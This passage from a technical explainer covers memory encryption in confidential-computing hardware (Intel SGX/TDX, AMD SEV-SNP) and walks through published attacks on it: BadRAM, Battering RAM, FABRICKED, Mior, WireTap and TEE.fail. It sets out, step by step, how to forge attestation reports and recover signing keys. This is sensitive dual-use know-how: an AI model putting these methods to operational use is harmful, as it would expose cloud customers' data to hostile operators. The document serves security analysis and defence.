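This is deterministic encryption, and it weakens all three guarantees. Anyone recording the bus can see that the value changed and then changed back. If they know from another source that *a* stands for 0, they can tell that the value is 0 whenever *a* appears. In *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*, Intel (2026) calls the method a codebook and warns that an attacker who sees the ciphertext repeatedly can build a dictionary for each 16-byte block.

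A dictionary works well for blocks that take only a few values. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted signing keys by finding such blocks in cryptographic code. A dictionary is useless for a block that holds a fresh random value every time.

The other two guarantees are weaker. If an attacker alters a ciphertext, the 16 bytes decrypt to noise. The processor has no tag to check, so it passes the noise to the program. If the attacker puts *a* back after the program has written *b*, *a* decrypts cleanly to 0.

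### Intel's ownership bits and integrity modes

Removing the tree also raised the problem of memory aliasing, where two addresses point to the same memory cell, which needed no special hardware to exploit. This worried Johnson and colleagues because server memory controllers have many settings for spreading data across modules, and a bad combination could create aliases by accident or by design. Host software could then use an unprotected address to overwrite an enclave's memory or replay old contents. AES-XTS doesn't detect this, as the tree would have.

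Intel's main answer is an ownership bit for each line. Server memory modules have extra storage for error-correcting codes (ECC), and Intel took one of those bits to record whether protected code last wrote the line. The memory controller checks it on reads:

- If ordinary software reads a protected line, it gets a fixed value, so it can't see even the ciphertext.
- If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software wrote, it also gets a fixed value, along with an error. Intel treats this as an attack, and in the original design SGX shuts down.

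The bit can't detect two aliased addresses that both lie inside the protected region, because both count as protected. Johnson and colleagues concluded that no hardware could detect this while the server runs. Trusted firmware instead checks for such aliases once, at startup, so it misses any that appear later. The Battering RAM interposer exploits this gap by creating an alias after startup.

TDX has the same kind of ownership bit. The controller doesn't check the bit when someone writes a whole line, so a hypervisor can still overwrite a CVM's memory. Doing so clears the bit, and the CVM gets an error when it next reads that line. TDX also gives each CVM its own encryption key, while all SGX enclaves on a server share one.

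Intel calls this combination of encryption and ownership bits "logical integrity". According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, it is the default mode for TDX. It depends on the processor to set the bit and on the memory module to store it correctly. The module stores the bit next to the data, so an attacker who blocks a write to the module leaves both the old data and its old bit in place, and that bit still marks the data as protected.

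#### Cryptographic integrity

Intel also offers a stronger mode, "cryptographic integrity", which adds a 28-bit MAC to each line. The processor uses a secret key to compute the MAC from the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit. It therefore detects a line that someone has altered, moved from another address or encrypted under another CVM's key. The mode also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows.

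The MAC fits in the ECC storage, so checking it needs no extra memory accesses and storing it takes up no ordinary memory. But it leaves less room for error correction, which makes the server less able to recover from memory faults and gives operators a reason to leave the mode off. In a notice about WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommended the mode as additional protection against aliasing attacks and listed the 5th Generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 with P-cores as processors that support it.

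Client SGX also used a MAC. It was twice as long and, more importantly, included the version counter. The new MAC has no counter, so an old line with its old MAC passes the check. Intel rates the mode's integrity against physical attackers as "partial" in its table of security properties, which lists no replay protection. With the mode switched on, DDRop forged an attestation by discarding writes instead of altering data.

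### AMD's Reverse Map Table

AMD's SEV-SNP stops hostile software with a Reverse Map Table instead of an ownership bit on each line. The table stores each page's owner and the address at which the owner expects to find that page.

AMD's two older systems, SEV and SEV-ES, encrypted memory but did not stop the hypervisor from rearranging it. The hypervisor controls the tables that map a guest's physical addresses to the system's, so it could give the guest the wrong page or restore an old copy of a page. The Reverse Map Table prevents both by enforcing a one-to-one mapping between the two sets of addresses, which the Linux kernel documentation describes in *AMD Memory Encryption*.

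Handing a page to a CVM takes two steps. First, the hypervisor assigns the page, and the processor records its owner and expected address in the table but marks it as not yet validated. The CVM then validates the page with an instruction that only it can use on its own pages. From then on, the processor checks the table whenever the CVM accesses the page or anything else tries to write to it.

A hypervisor can try to replace page X, which holds a CVM's data, with page Y by assigning Y to the same guest address and changing the translation tables to match. But every new assignment clears the validated mark, so the CVM gets an exception when it next reads that address. The CVM can detect that it already accepted a page there, and Asad and colleagues advise that it should shut down. If it accepted Y as well, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will.

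The table doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, because AMD relied on encryption to keep the contents secret. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, notes that Intel's SGX and TDX stop host software from reading or writing ciphertext, while AMD's SEV-SNP stops it only from writing. A hypervisor on SEV-SNP could therefore watch for repeated ciphertexts without an interposer.

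The hypervisor can ask for a guest's page to be moved, which makes the hardware encrypt the same data again with the new address's tweak. Schlueter, Wech and Shinde (2025, *Heracles*) turned this into a software attack on the guest's secrets by choosing the addresses. AMD's newer chips have an option called ciphertext hiding, which keeps the hypervisor from seeing a guest's ciphertext, and a CVM can refuse to start without it. Ciphertext hiding works at the memory controller, so it doesn't hide the ciphertext on the bus.

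#### What AMD means by integrity

AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP lists replay among the attacks the system prevents. SEV-SNP's basic principle is that a virtual machine reading a private page "must always read the value it last wrote" or get an exception. This provides freshness against a hypervisor, because restoring old ciphertext requires writing to the virtual machine's page, and the Reverse Map Table blocks that write.

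But the processor checks only who is requesting access and to which page, not whether the data in memory is current. An interposer acts after that check. When a CVM writes to its own page, the processor allows the write and sends it to memory. If the interposer discards the write on the way, the ownership table still lists the right owner and address, so the next read returns the old data without an exception.

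Intel's logical integrity works on the same principle. Both mostly control which software may access a piece of memory, and neither verifies that its contents are the latest. Cryptographic integrity checks the contents but can't detect whether they are out of date.

### The guarantees by product

All of these products are designed to provide the three guarantees against hostile software. The table shows what they offer against an attacker with hardware on the memory bus. "Partial" confidentiality means the attacker can't decrypt memory from just one copy but can learn about the data from ciphertexts that repeat over time.

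| Product | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client SGX | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scalable SGX and TDX, logical integrity | Partial | No | No |
| Scalable SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity | Partial | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

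## BadRAM: memory modules that misreport their size

SEV-SNP's Reverse Map Table can stop a hypervisor from writing to a customer's memory only if each memory cell has a single address. In the BadRAM attack, an attacker rewrites the SPD chip on a memory module so that each cell has two addresses. The table protects the address the customer's CVM uses, but the hypervisor can write to the same cell through the other address.

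Researchers from KU Leuven, the University of Lübeck and the University of Birmingham reported BadRAM to AMD in February 2024 and published it that December, when AMD announced its fix. Wilke, who led the work with Jesse De Meulemeester, included the full paper as a chapter of a doctoral dissertation.

The attacker needs brief access to one of the server's memory modules and administrator rights on the server, which a TEE should withstand. Data center employees and anyone who handles the modules before delivery have that physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the equipment costs about $10, mostly for a small microcontroller board and a memory socket. Once the module is back in the server, the attacker carries out the rest of the attack remotely in software, and an inspector who opens the machine will find no added hardware.

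### One address bit too many

The BIOS cannot authenticate the data it reads from an SPD chip. Hobbyists have edited this data to change a module's speed, and counterfeiters have done so to sell fake modules.

Suppose a server has a single 16 GB module. That is 2^34 bytes, so the processor needs 34 bits to address them. An attacker changes the SPD chip to report 32 GB, or 2^35 bytes, and the processor starts using a 35th bit. The module has no use for that bit and ignores it, so the cell that an address *A* reaches is

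cell(*A*) = *A* mod 2^34

Addresses *A* and *A* + 2^34 therefore refer to the same physical memory location. For example, the addresses at 5 GB and 21 GB share one byte.

Suppose a CVM owns the page at 5 GB and the hypervisor owns the page at 21 GB. When the hypervisor writes to 21 GB, the processor looks up that page in the Reverse Map Table, finds that the hypervisor owns it and allows the write, but the data goes to the CVM's memory. The hypervisor must also flush the processor's caches, because the processor treats the two addresses as unrelated and can cache a separate copy for each.

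The researchers call the extra bit a "ghost" bit. Memory chips arrange their cells in rows and columns, and the researchers added the bit by making the SPD chip report twice as many rows. Processors usually take the row number from the highest address bits, so the two addresses of a cell are far apart and less likely to collide by accident. The operating system would overwrite its own data if it used both halves of the doubled memory, so the researchers configured Linux not to use the upper half. After that, the machines were largely stable.

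Some large modules already use every row bit that the memory standard allows, so they have no room for a ghost bit. The limit depends on how many ranks, or groups of chips, the module has. With one rank, the attack works on DDR4 modules of up to 16 GB and DDR5 modules of up to 32 GB. With eight ranks, those limits rise to 128 GB and 256 GB. This doesn't protect servers much, because they have many memory slots and the attack needs only one altered module.

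### Finding the second address

Unlike in the example, the memory controller in a real server spreads neighboring addresses across channels and banks to speed up access, so the ghost bit may not match any single bit of the physical address. It did match a single bit on the Intel machines that the researchers tested. Their AMD server split memory into several regions, each with its own rule for where the second address lay.

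An attacker can find the second address of *A* by writing a random value there and searching the rest of memory for it. Scrambling gets in the way, because the controller combines the data with a pattern that depends on the address. If *S* is that pattern and *B* is the second address, a value *m*₁ written at *A* reads back at *B* as

*g*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *S*(*A*) ⊕ *S*(*B*)

The attacker doesn't know *S*, but can repeat the test with another random value, *m*₂. The patterns are the same both times and cancel out:

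*g*₁ ⊕ *g*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂

If this holds, *A* and *B* share a cell. AES encryption wouldn't cancel out this way, so the researchers turned it off during the search, which an administrator can do. The mapping stays the same as long as the memory configuration does, so one search is enough. The researchers say on the attack's website, *Rogue Memory*, that their tools finish the search in minutes, and they have published the code.

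### What the aliases allow on SEV-SNP

#### Corrupting and replaying a customer's memory

On the processors tested, a hypervisor on SEV-SNP could already read a CVM's ciphertext, and the aliases also let it overwrite that ciphertext. The attacker can't choose what an altered block decrypts to, but random errors at the right moment can make some cryptographic code reveal its key.

The hypervisor can also replay old ciphertext, but only at the same physical address and in the same CVM, because the encryption uses an address tweak and a separate key for each CVM.

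The team's proof of concept for this part was modest. It scrambled a buffer inside a running CVM.

#### Rewriting the Reverse Map Table

The Reverse Map Table is also in ordinary memory, and the processor normally stops the hypervisor from writing to it directly. The researchers found that AMD doesn't encrypt the table, so the hypervisor can use an alias to change entries to any value, without having to replay old ones.

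BadRAM brings back SEVered, an attack on older AMD systems that AMD built SEV-SNP to prevent. Suppose a web server inside a CVM is about to send a public file. The hypervisor swaps the page that holds the file with one that holds secrets, and the CVM sends the decrypted secrets to the attacker. SEV-SNP normally blocks this swap because the hypervisor's translation tables no longer match the guest addresses in the Reverse Map Table. With BadRAM, the hypervisor can swap the addresses in that table too, so they match again. The page's validated mark stays set, so the CVM gets no exception.

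The researchers demonstrated the swap on their AMD server but did not rerun the rest of SEVered. They concluded that BadRAM essentially downgrades SEV-SNP to its predecessor, SEV-ES.

#### Swapping the launch measurement

The most damaging attack, which the team carried out in full, makes a backdoored CVM pass attestation. The host already has the customer's disk image and can start it as often as it likes without telling the customer:

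1. The host starts the genuine image. The AMD Secure Processor computes the correct launch measurement and stores it, encrypted, in the CVM's guest context page.
2. The host saves the ciphertext of the measurement and shuts the CVM down.
3. It starts a backdoored image and gives the Secure Processor the same physical page for the new guest context. This time the page holds the backdoored image's measurement.
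4. Before the launch is complete, the host uses an alias to replace the new ciphertext with the saved one.
5. The Secure Processor completes the launch. From then on, it signs reports that contain the genuine image's measurement.

The saved ciphertext still decrypts correctly because the Secure Processor uses one key for the guest context pages of every CVM and changes it only when the server reboots. The researchers located the measurement by checking which part of the encrypted page changed as the Secure Processor loaded more of the image. The measurement is 48 bytes long but doesn't line up with the 16-byte encryption blocks, so they had to replace 64 bytes. This also overwrote some neighboring settings, but did no harm because both launches used the same settings.

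AMD's second check also fails. The customer can give the host a signed "ID block" with the expected measurement, and the Secure Processor will not complete the launch if the actual measurement differs. But the host restores the genuine measurement before the Secure Processor compares the two.

The researchers tried this on a common setup in which a customer releases a disk key after a successful attestation. The CVM first boots a small environment that requests the report, receives the key and unlocks the disk. They put a backdoor in that environment that passed the key to the host, which could then read and change everything on the disk. After the CVM switches to the system on the encrypted disk, the customer can no longer inspect the boot environment and sees no sign of the attack.

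The attack ran on a server with a 3rd Generation Epyc processor and one altered DDR4 module. A real AMD chip signs the attestation report, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key, and the customer can't detect the fraud by checking the certificates or the chip ID.

### Results on Intel and Arm designs

The researchers also tested altered modules on three Intel systems. In the table, "read" means seeing the ciphertext, and "write" and "replay" mean changing it without the processor detecting the change.

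| TEE | Memory tested | Read | Write | Replay | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None at the time |
| Client SGX | DDR4 | Yes | No | No | MAC and counter tree |
| Scalable SGX | DDR4 | No | No | No | Ownership bit, boot-time alias check |
| TDX | DDR5 | No | No | No | Boot-time alias check |

Client SGX has no alias check, and a small Intel desktop computer started normally with an altered module. The encryption in client SGX detects tampering, but every write changes the ciphertext, so BadRAM still reveals where the enclave writes. By comparing the ciphertext before and after, the researchers could tell which of the 64 lines in a page a test enclave had written to. Page faults alone reveal only the page. The much more expensive bus analyzer that Lee and colleagues used also showed reads, which BadRAM can't detect because they leave the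 ciphertext unchanged.

On Scalable SGX, the result depended on the size of the protected region. When the region was small enough that every alias fell outside it, enclaves ran, but reading their memory through an alias returned only zeros, which is the expected effect of the ownership bit. When the team enlarged the region to include both addresses of some memory cells, the server failed to boot and gave an unspecific error code. The error disappeared when they shrank the region again.

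The TDX server booted with altered modules, but neither TDX nor SGX would start, even if only one module was altered. The researchers concluded that Intel checks all of the memory on these machines.

The researchers couldn't test Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which also protects whole virtual machines, because no hardware was on sale, so they relied on design documents. Arm keeps CCA's most critical data on the chip or gives it extra integrity protection. The exception is the Granule Protection Table (Arm's counterpart to AMD's Reverse Map Table), which is in external memory. The memory encryption Arm recommends provides neither integrity nor freshness. The researchers thought CCA could be vulnerable unless chip makers add an alias check.

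### When the attacker needs no physical access

The module standards require manufacturers to lock the part of the SPD chip that stores the size. Anyone holding the module can undo the lock, but software on the server can't. The researchers examined 24 DDR4 and DDR5 modules and found two, both DDR4 desktop modules from Corsair, with that part unlocked. This showed that a software-only attack was plausible, but they did not carry one out on SEV-SNP because neither module fits the servers they tested.

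Some chipsets block software from writing to any SPD chip, even on an unlocked module, although some motherboards let the owner turn off this protection in the BIOS settings.

A malicious BIOS could also give the memory controller the wrong size, without any change to the SPD chip. Laptops with soldered memory often have no SPD chip, and their BIOS supplies the figures from its own stored copy. Writing a malicious BIOS for a server is much harder than editing an SPD chip, since the code is proprietary and the server may accept only signed versions.

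AMD accepts that both routes exist. Its bulletin on the flaw, CVE-2024-21944, lists three possible attackers: one with physical access, one with full software privileges on a machine with a "non-compliant DIMM", and one who controls BIOS updates (AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*). AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, or medium severity, and its effect on confidentiality as "none". The confidentiality rating is hard to reconcile with an attack that gave the host a customer's disk key.

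### Boot-time alias checks

Checking every address for an alias would mean writing and reading all of memory, which takes too long on a large server. The paper describes a much faster method that tests one address bit at a time. Trusted code picks two addresses that differ only in that bit, writes a random value to the first and reads the second. If the same value comes back, the module is ignoring the bit. Only 34 address bits distinguish the 2^34 lines in a terabyte, so a few dozen tests can replace billions of reads and writes. In the 16 GB example, a single test of addresses 0 and 2^34 would expose the ghost bit.

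The code that runs the check must not depend on the BIOS, because the BIOS may be supplying the false information. Before BadRAM, Intel had the startup check that Johnson and colleagues described. Since the 4th Generation Xeon, a separate Intel module has run it without relying on the BIOS. Intel hasn't published how the check searches for aliases.

AMD added its check in response to BadRAM. It told the researchers that physical attacks were outside SEV-SNP's scope, but that it would fix this one because the attack was cheap and the fix was relatively easy. The Secure Processor's startup code now tests how the memory responds to each address bit and compares the result with the SPD data. AMD released the firmware for its 3rd and 4th Generation Epyc processors and recommended that operators buy modules with locked SPD chips.

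Customers can't install this firmware. It has to pass through BIOS vendors, server makers and cloud providers, and each server must restart to use it. A hostile operator could also keep the old version. The new firmware therefore adds a bit to the attestation report, ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE, which shows that the check has run since the last reset and found no aliases. The protection is useful only to a relying party that checks this bit or requires a recent enough firmware version.

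Permanently locking the SPD chip gives limited protection, because an attacker can replace the chip. DDR3 allowed such locking, and the researchers replaced the SPD chip on a locked DDR3 module with a small computer that supplied false data. This produced aliases on an old Dell desktop.

The BadRAM paper also warned that an interposer could behave normally during a boot-time check and redirect addresses later. It cited a slow DDR3 prototype from 2016 that could already redirect memory accesses. The researchers' next attack, Battering RAM, waited until after boot to redirect addresses and got past Intel's and AMD's checks, The Hacker News (2025) reported. AMD did not extend its fix to cover aliasing by an attacker with physical access to the motherboard. In its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* notice, AMD said it planned no mitigation because the attack was out of scope.

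### Misrouting memory in software

An attacker can also interfere with addresses inside the processor, without tampering with a memory module. In 2026 Christopher Domas released *skitter-creek-bath-salts*, a project that changes how the memory controller maps addresses to cells while the machine is running. The processor performs its security checks before this mapping, so the controller accesses a different location from the one that was checked. According to Four Signals' *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026), the project targets AMD's Family 14h to 16h processors, which predate SEV.

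Researchers at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP with a related idea. According to their XCA website, current AMD processors consist of several smaller chips connected by a network called the Infinity Fabric. Host software configures part of that network, and in this attack the host changes where the Secure Processor's own reads and writes go, whereas *BadRAM* makes two addresses lead to one memory cell.

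*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) diverted the Secure Processor's writes while it was setting up SEV-SNP. The Secure Processor reported success, but the Reverse Map Table was never properly initialized. The host could then read and write a CVM's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack worked every time and needed no physical access. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) moved the addresses of the processor's internal devices, such as the power management unit, to make the Secure Processor write values the attacker chose. A third attack, *STALEUS* (2026), breaks the mechanism that keeps the Secure Processor's view of memory consistent with that of the main cores, without changing the routing.

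The most recent of these, XCA's *Mior* (2026), sends the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The device returns the expected responses, so the Secure Processor's startup checks pass while the real memory stays unprotected. Mior requires control of the BIOS as well as the hypervisor. AMD treats Mior, unlike interposer attacks, as something to fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company had listed new SEV firmware dated August 12 and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

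## Battering RAM: redirecting addresses on a running DDR4 server

A startup check for aliases stays valid only as long as nobody changes how addresses reach memory cells. Intel anticipated that host software might try this, and says its firmware checks the memory configuration and then locks the settings before enabling SGX or TDX. The technology news site InfoQ recommended the same kind of lock in its report on Domas's software attack on older AMD chips. But locking the processor's settings doesn't protect the wires between the processor and the memory module.

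Jesse De Meulemeester, David Oswald, Ingrid Verbauwhede and Jo Van Bulck published Battering RAM, an attack on the wires between the processor and memory, in September 2025. The paper was due to appear at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their interposer costs about $50. It acts like ordinary wiring while the server starts, then creates address aliases on command. The researchers used it to read and change the contents of Intel enclaves in plaintext, and to forge attestation reports on AMD servers that already had the fix for BadRAM.

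### An interposer that waits

To reach a cell in a DDR4 module, the memory controller first sends the row number, with one wire for each bit, and then the column number. The interposer sits between the module and its slot, with analog switches on the wires it can alter. Each switch is an electronic contact that passes on whatever voltage arrives, so the interposer doesn't have to decode or regenerate the fast signals. During startup the switches leave the signals unchanged, so the module passes the firmware's alias check.

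Later, a microcontroller flips the switches. According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), the board then grounds two of the row-address lines, A11 and A13. A grounded line always carries a 0, whatever the controller sends. If the switch grounds only line *k*, a request for row *r* opens

row(*r*) = *r* − 2^*k* if bit *k* of *r* is 1, and *r* otherwise.

With A11 grounded, for example, a request for row 2,053 opens row 5, because 2,053 = 2^11 + 5. The two row numbers are aliases until the switch returns to normal. Row 2,053 is then reachable again and still holds its old contents.

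Battering RAM redirects accesses between two real rows, whereas BadRAM's extra addresses had no cells of their own. The attacker can therefore send a write to the wrong row and then restore the wiring, leaving the intended row as it was. But the altered line affects every access to the module. While one line is grounded, half of the module's rows are out of reach, and the host will crash if it needs data stored in them.

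The interposer is cheap because it doesn't record anything. The $170,000 analyzer that Lee and colleagues priced had to keep up with the memory bus and store what it captured. In Battering RAM, the attacker's software makes the server's processor do all the reading and writing. The microcontroller only has to flip a switch at the right moment, and it can do this much more slowly than the bus runs.

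### One key for all enclaves

To read an enclave's data on Scalable SGX, the attacker needs an alias between two addresses that are both inside the protected region. If ordinary software reads the enclave's memory through an alias, the ownership bit causes the memory controller to return a fixed value. Johnson and colleagues had warned that a malicious enclave could use an alias within the protected region to access another enclave's memory, but Intel checks for these aliases only at startup.

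A hostile operator can easily supply the malicious enclave, since the host's owner can start one at any time. The next obstacle is the address tweak. Suppose a victim enclave stores a secret *P* at address *V*, and the interposer makes address *B*, in the attacker's enclave, lead to the same cell. The cell contains

*C* = E(*P* ⊕ *T*(*V*)) ⊕ *T*(*V*)

where *T*(*V*) is the tweak for address *V*. When the attacker's enclave reads *B*, the processor decrypts with the tweak for *B* and returns

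*X* = D(*C* ⊕ *T*(*B*)) ⊕ *T*(*B*).

*X* looks like noise, but the attacker can reverse the operation. If the enclave later writes *X* to *B*, the processor computes E(*X* ⊕ *T*(*B*)) ⊕ *T*(*B*), which is *C* again. The alias therefore lets the attacker save a ciphertext and restore it, even though no software on the machine can read the ciphertext directly.

To turn the saved ciphertext into plaintext, the attacker needs the processor to decrypt it with the tweak for *V*. The researchers did this by replaying a victim's ciphertext into a new enclave that they controlled, as Keysight describes. In terms of the formulas, the attack goes as follows:

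1. The attacker saves the ciphertext at *V* through the alias.
2. The host takes the physical page containing *V* away from the victim and gives it to the attacker's new enclave.
3. The attacker puts *C* back into the cell and restores the normal wiring.
4. The new enclave reads *V*. The processor uses the same key and the same tweak as it did for the victim, and returns *P*.

Writing works in the opposite direction. The attacker's enclave stores a chosen value at *V*, and the attacker saves the resulting ciphertext and replays it once the victim owns the page. For both reading and writing, the attacker must clear the relevant data from the processor's caches, or the requests won't reach the memory module.

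Step 4 works only because every enclave on the processor uses the same memory encryption key. Johnson and colleagues explain that SGX has always used access controls inside the processor, rather than encryption, to separate enclaves. The first SGX chips also used one key for all enclaves, but this did little harm because the tree of counters detected replayed data. Intel later removed the tree but kept the shared key, so anyone who could replay a ciphertext could have it decrypted.

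Each processor in a two-processor server has its own key, so the two enclaves share a key only if they use memory attached to the same processor. The key also changes when the server restarts, which makes any ciphertext saved earlier useless.

#### From enclave memory to Intel's attestation keys

Intel's own attestation enclaves keep their data in the same protected region, under the same key. In the summary of their talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) call Battering RAM the first successful attack on Scalable SGX's single-key memory. They report using it to extract the platform provisioning key, from which Intel's Provisioning Certification Enclave derives the PCK. With the PCK, an attacker can certify their own attestation key and sign a report for an enclave that never ran.

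Stealing the provisioning key also has a longer-lasting effect than reading a customer's data, because restarting the server replaces the memory encryption key but not the secrets behind the server's identity. Johnson and colleagues explain that the processors in a multiprocessor server generate a common set of root keys during the machine's first setup and store encrypted copies in flash memory so that the keys survive a restart. The attacker can therefore remove the interposer after extracting the provisioning key and continue forging reports.

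### A separate key for each virtual machine

The same trick does not expose a CVM's memory on SEV-SNP. The AMD Secure Processor generates a new key for each CVM it starts, even if two boot identical images, as Asad and colleagues note. If the attacker replays a victim's ciphertext into another CVM at the same address, the tweak matches but the key does not, so the ciphertext decrypts to noise.

An attacker can still replay old data into the CVM it came from. The hypervisor writes the old ciphertext to one of its own pages, which the processor allows because the Reverse Map Table lists the hypervisor as the owner. The interposer redirects the write to the victim's page. The victim then reads an old value, such as an earlier count of remaining PIN guesses, without any error.

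The table shows what an attacker gets by putting saved ciphertext back in different places, before the server restarts.

| Where the attacker replays the ciphertext | Scalable SGX | SEV-SNP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any other address | Noise | Noise |
| Same address, same enclave or CVM | Old value | Old value |
| Same address, different enclave or CVM | Readable data | Noise |
| Same address, guest context page of a different CVM | Not applicable | Valid launch measurement |

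The weakness in the last row breaks AMD's attestation. The Secure Processor still encrypts every guest context page with the same key until the server restarts, so a measurement saved from one CVM decrypts correctly in another CVM's page.

Battering RAM repeats BadRAM's most damaging attack, making a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a legitimate one. In BadRAM, the hypervisor reached the guest context page through an address created by the module's false size, whereas in Battering RAM it uses one of its own addresses, which the interposer redirects to that page.

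AMD's fix for BadRAM doesn't stop Battering RAM. The firmware checks for aliases at startup, finds none because none exist yet, and sets ALIAS_CHECK_COMPLETE in the attestation report. A relying party that requires this bit, as it should, will still accept the forged report. De Meulemeester and colleagues say they completely bypassed attestation on up-to-date systems and could plant persistent backdoors in the protected virtual machines.

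Separate keys therefore protect AMD's customers less than the table might suggest. The attacker can't decrypt a running CVM's memory by replaying it elsewhere, but a customer who believes a forged report may send a disk key to the attacker's backdoored machine. AMD acknowledged in its notice that the attack could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP guests. For BadRAM, which forged reports in much the same way, AMD had rated the effect on confidentiality as "none".

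### What the attacker needs

Someone has to open the server once, take out a memory module and put it back with the interposer underneath. KU Leuven mentions data center maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to this access. Once the interposer is installed, the attacker works in software, but needs full control of the host to assign physical pages, start enclaves or virtual machines, and clear the caches. A thief in the server room without administrator rights couldn't carry out these attacks, nor could a remote hacker who controlled the hypervisor but had no one to install the interposer.

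KU Leuven's announcement says that the attack leaves no trace, which is fair if it means traces that the server's software can detect. A person inspecting the machine during the attack could still find the interposer, which has to stay in the memory slot.

*TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for vouching for a machine's owner, argues that servers in tightly guarded data centers are more resistant to such attacks. This is true of attacks by outsiders, but it is much less reassuring to customers who bought confidential computing to protect themselves from the data center's operator, who controls both the guards and the host software.

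#### One server generation from each vendor

The interposer supports only DDR4. Scalable SGX first appeared on Intel's 3rd Generation Xeon and SEV-SNP on AMD's 3rd Generation Epyc, and both companies moved their main server lines to DDR5 in the next generation. The demonstrated attacks therefore apply to one generation from each vendor. Many older desktops with the original SGX also use DDR4, but their counter tree would detect the replayed data. The Hacker News's statement that Battering RAM affects all systems using DDR4 memory is therefore too broad.

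This design doesn't work on DDR5, which sends commands and addresses over a smaller set of shared wires instead of giving each bit of the row number its own wire. Opening a row takes two steps, and a wire that carries part of the row number in one step may carry part of the command code in the other. Grounding that wire permanently would corrupt commands as well as change the address, and the module would stop working properly. A DDR5 interposer has to act at the right moment, which takes faster and more complicated electronics than a switch that stays in one position. DDRop later showed that such a device was affordable.

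The researchers did not test Intel TDX because it runs only on DDR5 servers, which left open whether TDX would withstand the attack if someone built the hardware for DDR5. TDX gives each CVM its own key, so replaying ciphertext into another CVM would produce noise, as it does on SEV-SNP. In its default mode, however, TDX would not stop an attacker who could restore a CVM's old value together with its ownership bit.

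### How far Intel's cryptographic integrity helps

Neither vendor offered a fix for the affected servers. AMD considers the attack out of scope, and Intel said it would not assign the flaw a CVE number, the standard label for a security vulnerability. Intel acknowledged in its notice that an attacker can use the interposer to gain arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory and to attack attestation keys. It also said that Jethro Beekman and Raoul Strackx of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing software, had separately reported a potential attack using an interposer capable of replay.

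Intel's one technical recommendation was cryptographic integrity, the optional mode with a 28-bit MAC for each line of memory. The processors Intel listed for this mode, the 5th Generation Xeon and the Xeon 6 with P-cores, use DDR5, so the Battering RAM interposer doesn't work on them. The 3rd Generation Xeon, which the researchers broke, isn't on the list, so its owners would have to buy a new server to follow Intel's advice.

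On a processor that has the mode, the replay in the numbered steps above would fail. When the attacker's enclave writes *X* to address *B*, the memory controller calculates a new MAC that depends on the tweak for *B*. The new enclave then reads the line at *V*, and the controller checks it using the tweak for *V*. The MACs have about a 1 in 268 million (2^28) chance of matching. If they don't match, the controller returns a fixed pattern and an error instead of the secret. The attacker can restore the old ciphertext this way but not the old MAC, because the controller always writes a fresh one.

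The integrity mode doesn't help if the attacker instead stops a new write from reaching the cell, as DDRop did on DDR5 servers, because the old ciphertext and its old MAC both stay in place. Keysight reports that, according to Intel, the mode "mitigates the underlying flaw", but Intel's technical paper limits the benefit against physical attackers to cross-domain attacks "that do not involve replay".

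A more complete fix would have to change how the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption, and says that fixing it requires changing the processor's encryption engine. Randomizing the encryption would not be enough to stop Battering RAM. If the processor mixed a random number into each write and kept that number in memory next to the ciphertext, an attacker could save and replay the two together. To reject old data, the processor needs a record of the latest write that the attacker can't roll back, as the original SGX had in the on-chip root of its counter tree.

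## WireTap and TEE.fail: reading keys from encrypted memory traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail, two attacks from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, read memory traffic without changing it, whereas Battering RAM steals data by redirecting memory accesses. In both attacks, an interposer copies the signals between the processor and a memory module to a logic analyzer, which records them. The researchers then work out Intel's signing keys from the recorded ciphertext, without breaking the AES cipher or learning the memory encryption key.

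Alex Seto, Oytun Kuday Duran and colleagues presented WireTap, which works on DDR4 servers, at the ACM CCS security conference in 2025. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 that October, and its paper appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

Both attacks exploit the memory's deterministic encryption to build a dictionary of ciphertexts. A dictionary is practical only for data that can take few values, and code that signs messages writes such data to memory many times per signature.

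### Why one leaked nonce is enough

Intel's attestation enclaves sign with ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm that uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. Every signer starts from the same public point, *G*. Adding *k* copies of *G* gives the point *kG*. Computing *kG* from *k* is quick, but recovering *k* from *kG* is infeasible on a large enough curve. The multiples of *G* repeat after *n* steps, so ECDSA does its arithmetic modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*.

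The signer's private key is a secret number *d*. To sign a message whose hash is *h*, the signer:

1. picks a random secret number *k*, called a nonce, and uses it for this signature only
2. computes *kG* and takes *r* from the point's horizontal coordinate
3. computes *s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*) / *k* mod *n*

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Anyone who receives the message and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, so the private key is safe as long as the nonce is. If the nonce leaks, rearranging the equation gives the key:

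*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*

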